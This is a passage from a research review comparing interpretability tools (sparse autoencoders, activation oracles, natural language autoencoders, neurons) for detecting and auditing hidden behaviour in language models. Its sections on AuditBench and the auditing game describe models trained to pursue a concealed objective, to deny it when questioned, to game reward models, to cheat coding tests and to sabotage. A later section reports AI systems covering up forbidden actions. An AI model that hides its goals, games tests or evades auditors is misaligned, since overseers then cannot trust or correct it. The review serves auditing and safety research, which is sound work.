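After the researchers knew to look for test recognition, they could write some prompts that resembled a test and others that did not, and take the difference in activations. Once a concept is discovered, the detection and steering results for known concepts apply to it. Lindsey and colleagues expect the same for their own findings. They write that simpler tools such as linear probes may be enough to test a hypothesis, but that coming up with the hypothesis will often be the hardest part.

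Peng and colleagues also count the rhyme and addition cases as discovery, but their advice to check a discovery with labels instead of activations is harder to follow here than for headlines. Nobody can tell from the first line of a couplet whether Claude has already selected "rabbit" as the rhyme. Checking this still requires activations, but it may not require a dictionary. One could have Claude write thousands of couplets, record the last word of each and train a probe to predict that word from the activation at the line break. The probe would have to do better than a guess based on the first line alone, because that line already narrows down the rhymes. Even then, the probe would show only that the information is present, and an intervention would still be needed to show that Claude uses it.

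Wang and colleagues went on to use the toxic persona feature itself as a detector. Its change in activity perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had chosen the feature for its behaviour in many of the same misaligned models. Two other results are more informative:

- They mixed correct and incorrect training data in different proportions. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.
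- They trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests. The resulting model also scored zero for misalignment, but the feature was more active than in a model trained not to cheat. Other tests showed that the cheating model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

In both cases, the feature gave a warning when the standard test did not. It also distinguished jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a lawless character from harmless prompts (AUC 0.96) and from other jailbreaks (AUC 0.93). But another language model had already labelled these prompts, and an ordinary probe trained on those labels would probably have done at least as well, judging by the earlier detection tests.

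### Would a simpler method have found the same things?

None of these studies used both a dictionary and a simpler method to look for the same unknown mechanism and counted which found more. Lindsey and colleagues believe they would not have guessed many of their findings, but they call this a subjective judgement, and they did not record their guesses beforehand or run a blind comparison. They say that when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. These times exclude training the transcoder.

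Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with ordinary neurons, after setting weak neuron activity to zero. The transcoders matched the model's outputs better at a similar level of interpretability and gave graphs with shorter paths. These comparisons measure the quality of the graphs but not how many correct explanations people get from them, and the team notes that neurons can also give useful insights.

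Wang and colleagues say that SAEs led to faster progress than simpler methods but give no figures. They also describe work by Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models more aligned. Finding a direction that controls the behaviour therefore did not require a dictionary. The SAE's advantage was that it split the change into parts people could interpret, such as a toxic character and several kinds of sarcasm.

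Even the idea of a persona could have come from a simpler source, a model's own reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers, and then read the reasoning it wrote before answering. The model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona or mentioned characters from well-known jailbreaks. This text suggested the same explanation as the SAE, but it could not provide a feature for researchers to turn up or down. Audits of models with planted behaviours allow a more direct comparison of methods, because the organisers know what there is to find.

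## Discovery test: auditing models with planted behaviours

To plant a behaviour, researchers train a language model to act in some unusual way and to conceal it. They then ask an investigator who knows nothing about the training to find the behaviour. The investigator does not know which concept to look for, but the researchers do, so they can count misses as well as successes.

SAEs have mostly performed poorly in these audits so far. They helped in an early case where the SAE's training data described the planted behaviour, but added little or nothing in two comparisons from 2026.

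### The auditing game

In 2025, Sam Marks and other researchers at Anthropic held an *auditing game*, in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly, even when this was bad for the user. Reward models score a language model's answers during training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired this objective. The model's pretraining data included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study claiming that all reward models share 52 preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as not wanting an answer to recommend a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of them and to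 hide that it was doing so. An investigator might soon notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but would find it much harder to work out what connects this to dozens of other oddities.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. People who have learned the answer cannot be tested again, so Anthropic researchers later gave the same model to automated agents, which are language models with tools for questioning and inspecting it. These agents could find the objective when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the made-up documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out.

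This makes it doubtful how much the SAE itself contributed. If a feature fires on the invented study, looking up the feature is an indirect way to search the training data, which an auditor with access to the data could search directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern and note that success at the task had depended on access to the training data. They also suspect that an SAE may lack features for concepts that are rare in its own training data, or for concepts that a model infers by combining many documents. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden in a model can't ensure that the SAE's training data cover it.

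### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench extends the test to 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, one becomes much too enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and one defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Other behaviours are harder to notice because they appear only in certain settings. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

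Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI system called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and then told each model that it was PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, when asked, models trained on documents confessed to their planted behaviours on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on 9%. They therefore trained every model not to confess, making a separate version with each of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing. KTO also penalises answers that confess, and it reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways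 of preventing confessions give 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model and change that model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. It had either no other tools or one of 12 additional ones. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

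Some of the tools are *black-box* tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs:

- *Text completion* gives the model a piece of raw text to continue, without the usual chat format.
- *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer.
- *Petri*, a separate auditing agent, holds many conversations with the model, and the investigator can read the results.

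The first three also came in a scaffolded version, in which another language model writes varied prompts, runs them all and returns the answers.

Five *white-box* tools used the model's activations. One was an SAE trained by Goodfire. To use it, the researchers ran 50 general prompts through the audited model and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The other four tools were the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about activations.

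| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Neither the SAE nor the logit lens helped much on any type of model. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions were the best white-box tools, but all three scaffolded black-box tools did better.

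The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On document-trained models that had been trained with SFT not to confess, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models given the same SFT training, the tools made almost no difference. When the researchers used KTO instead of SFT, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

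The black-box tools also led mainly on the document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits after SFT and 82.6% after KTO, probably because continuing raw text resembles how these models learned about PRISM-4. It may not have that advantage on models that acquired an unwanted behaviour some other way. On conversation-trained models with KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone. AuditBench therefore gives reasons to prefer prompting over SAEs on the easier models, but it found no good method for the hardest ones.

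### When the evidence doesn't help

The SAE did make a clear difference in one case, a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs. With the SAE it succeeded in eight, after it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government and asked about those subjects. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the tools may work less well on a new model.

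In other cases, the tool produced relevant evidence but the agent did not reach the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE list included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by asking ordinary coding questions and never tested for the cheating.

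Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*. They measured a tool's output separately by running the tool without an investigator and asking a language model whether the results contained information that would identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this measure often failed to improve the audits, for several reasons:

- The agent used some tools too little. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.
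- Some tools drew the agent away from better strategies. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often. It found one model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found another's concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.
- Some outputs were misleading. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent then investigated the false confessions.
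- The agent had trouble turning a clue into a specific hypothesis. Petri described a model's growing enthusiasm correctly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

The last problem matters most for SAEs, because Peng and colleagues' argument for discovery relies on a list of candidate concepts that somebody can then check. In AuditBench, the list often included only a subject, such as programming, while the planted behaviour was a particular way of acting when that subject came up. The agent still had to guess the behaviour before it could test for it.

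### How far AuditBench counts against SAEs

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, caused some of the failures. It was a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of a long list of features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable.

The choice of prompts probably also limited the SAE. The tool always took features from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose others. If a model behaves oddly only when a user mentions Anthropic, the relevant features may never be active on those prompts. None of the white-box tools helped to find that behaviour, while scaffolded user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs after SFT, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the activation oracle faced the same restriction and still did better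 overall than the SAE.

The dictionary was a poor match for the audited models. Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama before the planted behaviours existed, so it may have lacked a feature for anything new that the fine-tuning introduced. The tool also listed the strongest features rather than those that had changed most since fine-tuning, and much of that list would look the same for a model without planted behaviours. OpenAI had instead found its toxic persona feature by comparing a model before and after training.

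Other work suggests that comparing the fine-tuned models with the original would have helped. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others, in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that only used prompts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original. This also helped an auditor find planted behaviours and required no trained dictionary. So if AuditBench underestimates SAEs because it left out this comparison, it may also underestimate simpler ways of reading activations.

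AuditBench also doesn't show how often a tool raises a false alarm. Every model had a planted behaviour, the agent had this information, and the scoring ignored nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. A company about to release a model needs to know whether there is anything to find, so a smaller test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models had not learned to hide what they were doing.

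### Activation oracles

An activation oracle receives an activation in place of a word, together with a question such as "What language is this text in?" It generates its answer in sentences, whereas an SAE is limited to a fixed list of features.

To train an oracle, researchers need activations whose contents they already know. They can get these by giving a model an instruction, recording an activation from later in the conversation, and asking the oracle a question that the instruction answers. For example, if the instruction was to invent a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, the oracle should be able to predict what the assistant will talk about. Training on simpler tasks first, such as reproducing the words that came just before the activation, makes the oracle better at answering questions.

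This dependence on known answers is a weakness, because an auditor wants to learn things that nobody knew when training the oracle. An idea in the question can also carry over into the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. When they asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

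### Turning activations into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed *natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) at Anthropic to get readable descriptions without questions or labels. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs instead of a set of feature strengths.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* V receives an activation h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* R receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the squared error small:

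L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description written by V from h

The researchers can train the reconstructor by ordinary regression because they know which activation it should produce. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. For their public models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

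This loss doesn't require the description to be understandable, or even true. The two models could develop a code that people couldn't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, a penalty helped keep the descriptions readable.

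They measured reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The initial training on summaries gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to 0.6 to 0.8. To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

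### The auditing game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model from the 2025 auditing game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not know about the original game. It could talk to the model and, in some versions of the test, use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. This time the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that did not include the invented Oxford study.

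An audit succeeded if the agent's report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, but not if the report only listed the habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | the agent could find the root cause | no reliable improvement |
| All of it | higher success rate | no reliable improvement |
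| Pretraining data only | no benefit | no reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and ran the NLA on the answer. Some of its descriptions connected the chocolate to known reward model biases. The SAE had features for chocolate in recipes and for other individual habits, but none for the idea that linked them. The NLA's advantage was limited to finding this idea, since it did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

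Plain search did very well when agents could search only the pretraining data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and searched mainly there.

The NLA had one advantage over the SAE in this comparison. It started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the Oxford study. Auditors can make such a copy of any model whose weights they have, so the comparison is a fair test of which tool is more useful. But it doesn't show how much of the NLA's descriptions came from the activation. The activation might have encoded only chocolate, and the verbalizer might have added the study from its own weights.

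Some evidence suggests that the activation did matter. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned specific habits but not reward models, although that NLA presumably started with the same knowledge. Earlier work also found features for reward model bias near the middle of the network but not in later layers. This fits the view that the verbalizer was using information present only at certain layers, though it may also have added to that information.

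The researchers had also changed the grading rules from the earlier automated audits so that reports could earn credit for evidence from the model's activations as well as from its training data. They hand-graded 22 reports to adjust the new rules before applying them to all the audits. The change seems reasonable, but it favours tools that read activations, and the team that made it also invented NLAs. An SAE also reads activations, so it could have benefited from the change too, but it did not.

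### Invented explanations

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, an NLA described a plan to end on "rabbit" but also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean history, it named a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage did not mention. The rate of such errors did not fall during training.

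Some patterns in the errors help readers judge a description. Statements about the general theme of a text were right more often than names, quotations and other details. Statements that the NLA repeated at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to use as a check on individual statements.

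These patterns come from statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Auditors care more about statements they can't check this way, such as a claim that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make this suspicion stronger or weaker. The NLA detected it less often when they steered the model away from recognising tests, and generally less often when they made the test prompts more realistic. It found signs of the suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model had never mentioned it in writing. The researchers advise using these rates only for comparisons, because the rates don't measure how strongly a model believes anything.

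Researchers can also test a description by editing it and steering the model with the result. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", then used the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions as a steering vector. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected the answer, but not precisely enough to control it reliably.

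The most convincing use was on a problem nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

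In another case, the same model reported 491 as the answer to a sum after a rigged calculator had returned 492. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and ignored the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, in which an SAE feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question. The dictionary therefore helped to test a hypothesis that came from the NLA. Peng and colleagues recommend using dictionaries to generate hypotheses instead, but an SAE feature is a simple calculation on the activation, which leaves less room for invention than the NLA's text does.

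SAEs also need much less compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end graphics processors. It might be practical to run an SAE or a probe on everything a model reads and writes, and use an NLA only on passages that look suspicious.

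### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to break models down into understandable components and explain how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved much of its effort to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving practical.

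Lindsey gives two further reasons for the change. First, newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Second, AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why.

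This was a judgement about where effort would produce results soonest, like Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to give SAE research lower priority. It does not show that decomposition cannot work. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

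## Reliability test: comparison with random dictionaries

A readable description of an SAE feature is weak evidence that the language model uses the concept described, although the feature may still capture something real in the texts. Most features have such descriptions, and researchers have often taken them as evidence that a dictionary has found concepts the model uses. Two groups tested this inference by replacing learned values with random ones, one group in the SAE and the other in the language model. The random versions often scored nearly as well on the standard measures.

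### Artificial activations with known concepts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, one for each concept, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, matching the number of concepts and the sparsity of the data. They counted a concept as recovered if at least one feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

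When all the concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features but lets the number vary between inputs, recovered three of the 3,200 concepts. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably good.

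Real concepts differ greatly in frequency, so the researchers repeated the test with some concepts up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. In this test, the most common 9% of concepts account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts. It misses the rare ones, as Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features also predicts.

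The concepts in this test occurred independently, unlike concepts in real text. On a separate benchmark with correlated concepts, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

### SAEs with frozen parts

There is no such answer key for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked whether the usual measures can at least distinguish a fully trained SAE from one that could learn only in part. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, along with three restricted versions:

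- *Frozen decoder*: the features' directions are random and never change. Training only adjusts when each feature fires.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder rows, which determine what each feature responds to, are random and never change. Training only adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the features' directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

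The table shows the results for BatchTopK. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept, such as a person's profession. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers replaced some of the feature strengths for one word, such as "Paris", with those for another, such as "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

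| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The JumpReLU results were similar. The soft-frozen version had an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for full training, and the other two had about 0.6.

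Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs. They quote the best restricted version for each measure, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but no single version matches full training on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the other comparisons do not show that the versions are equally good.

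The editing scores also need a baseline other than zero. An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but never change the target. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than making no edit. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so those comparisons are uninformative.

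The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a perpendicular component of length 0.6 learned during training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But this learned component does not explain the whole result. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the component to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691, but editing still scored 0.681 and probing 0.637.

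To measure interpretability, the researchers sampled 200 features from each version. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy then used the description to sort 100 other passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 that did not. The average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder.

This test examines only when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen version could train its encoder freely. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The test never uses the feature's direction, which is supposed to represent the model's concept. A readable description is therefore some evidence that the SAE has learned to respond to a pattern in the text, but it is not evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

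Restricted TopK SAEs also scored close to a fully trained one on Gemma. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models. If these measures can't show whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts, they can't show that TopK failed to recover them.

### SAEs on random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. They also used the models before any training. These random models can't predict text,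 so they should have no learned concepts beyond any in the embeddings.

The researchers then trained TopK SAEs on all the models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, and graded the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the AUC scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors. Scores fell almost to chance. For the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with an earlier result on single-layer models.

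The control suggests that the readable features come from the text. Any one passage contains only a few of the many words and subjects in a language, so text is already sparse. If an input is a sum of a few concept directions, multiplying it by a random matrix W preserves that structure:

W(s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …) = s₁(Wa₁) + s₂(Wa₂) + …

The directions change but the strengths do not, so a random layer still gives "dog" a consistent direction of its own, which an SAE can find. Real layers also have non-linear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps can make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which of the two effects matters more.

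The scoring method then gives these simple features high scores, because a feature that fires on one word is the easiest kind to describe from the passages where it fires most strongly. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, the passages where the feature does not fire are random, so even a rough description rules out most of them. A high score therefore does not require the model to have learned anything, and it does not distinguish a feature for a word from one for an idea.

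Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers claim only that average interpretability scores don't reveal a difference between what SAEs find in trained and random models, not that there is none. They cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

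### Learning about texts and about models

These results undermine the inference from "people can interpret this feature" to "the model uses this concept". They matter much less for discovering patterns in texts, because HypotheSAEs tests its descriptions on new texts without using the features. Even an SAE trained on a random network might reveal that headlines about dogs get more clicks. It would be less likely to suggest "expresses surprise", because many different words can convey surprise. A trained model should therefore still give better hypotheses, though neither study tested this.

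Readable features are not enough to establish a discovery about a model, so the rhyme and persona studies also changed the models' activations to test their explanations. The editing results suggest some caution about these tests too, because an edit can succeed with directions that are mostly random. This can happen because an edit transfers many feature strengths at once, and the features may carry the right information only in combination. Lindsey and colleagues also altered groups of features in Claude, so their results are better evidence that Claude planned the rhyme than that each "rabbit" feature is a unit Claude itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, which Lindsey and colleagues used, so it is unclear how a random transcoder would compare.

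### Features that match a concept but never fire

The test on artificial data counted a concept as recovered if a feature had the right direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) showed that a feature can have almost exactly the right direction and still never respond to the concept.

Bal trained a small network to store 32 artificial concepts in 8 dimensions, and it kept 22 of them. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each, a good one with K = 4 and a deliberately poor one with K = 13, and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar direction. To test a match, Bal gave the network inputs that contained only that concept, set the matched feature to zero and measured how much the output changed. In the good SAE, setting two of the 22 matched features to zero did not change the output because they never fired on their concepts, even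 though their cosine similarity to those concepts was above 0.999.

The cause was a pair of concepts pointing in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues had also seen in their tiny networks. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has (−1, 0). The SAE learns one feature with the direction (1, 0). When B is present, the dot product is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature fires only on A. Bal's matching measure ignores the sign, so it counts the feature as a match for both concepts. Korznikov and colleagues' measure keeps the sign, so it would count the feature as a match only for A.

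Such a feature cannot detect B, and removing it changes nothing when B is present. However, when Bal pushed the feature in the negative direction, the output moved towards B and other concepts hardly changed. Arad and colleagues also found in language models that a feature's response to a concept does not always match its effect on the output.

In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) were inactive, but only one of those 17 passed the cosine threshold of 0.90. The paper's abstract is therefore wrong to say that up to 77% of the features that pass the threshold are inactive. When Bal repeated the audit with a more reproducible training procedure, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poor SAE were inactive, as were 2 of the 22 that passed in the good one. Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Seven had a feature that passed, and one of those features never fired,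 but seven is too few to estimate a rate. A few features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, another sign that the closest feature is not always a good match.

### Reading neurons directly

If it is unclear whether a dictionary's features belong to the model, one can instead study units that certainly do, such as its MLP neurons. Neurons need no extra training and stay the same across analyses, whereas retraining an SAE can give different features. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed.

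In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal Goodfire essay from October 2026, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on the threshold below which activations are ignored. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

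A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested some of these claims on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on neurons and described them. With these descriptions, a judge could tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is easy to reject, so this test has the same weakness as the one for SAE features. In a harder test, new text written from a description made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

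The sparsity result looks less favourable across a wider range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons needed for each token falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could read that many neurons to understand one token, even if every neuron were readable. The study measured only sparsity, so it does not test Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job.

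Anthropic's researchers studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have different uses in different texts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John".

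These findings make neurons a serious alternative to dictionaries, but most of them do not come from comparing the two. Tigges and colleagues used random directions as a baseline. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples and found that these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. SAE features have shown the same pattern, so it remains unclear whether neurons or SAE features would make better detectors. It is also unclear which are better for discovery, because the audits of planted behaviours are not directly comparable. AuditBench and the neuron audit used different models, and only the neuron audit compared models before and after fine-tuning.

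The most direct comparisons of neurons with dictionaries come from studies that trace how a model computes its answers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace circuits that affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier got better graphs of a model's computation from transcoders than from neurons. Both results may be right, because the studies compared neurons with different kinds of dictionary. However, a sparse circuit is only a starting point for an explanation, and neither result establishes whether people discover more about a model by reading its neurons or by reading a dictionary.

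## Reliability test: texts on which a feature should fire but does not

A feature's label does not show when the feature fails to fire on relevant text. These misses matter most in monitoring, where someone may treat an inactive feature as evidence that the concept is absent.

### The word "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and took the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe and found the SAE feature whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. No Gemma Scope SAE did as well as the probes.

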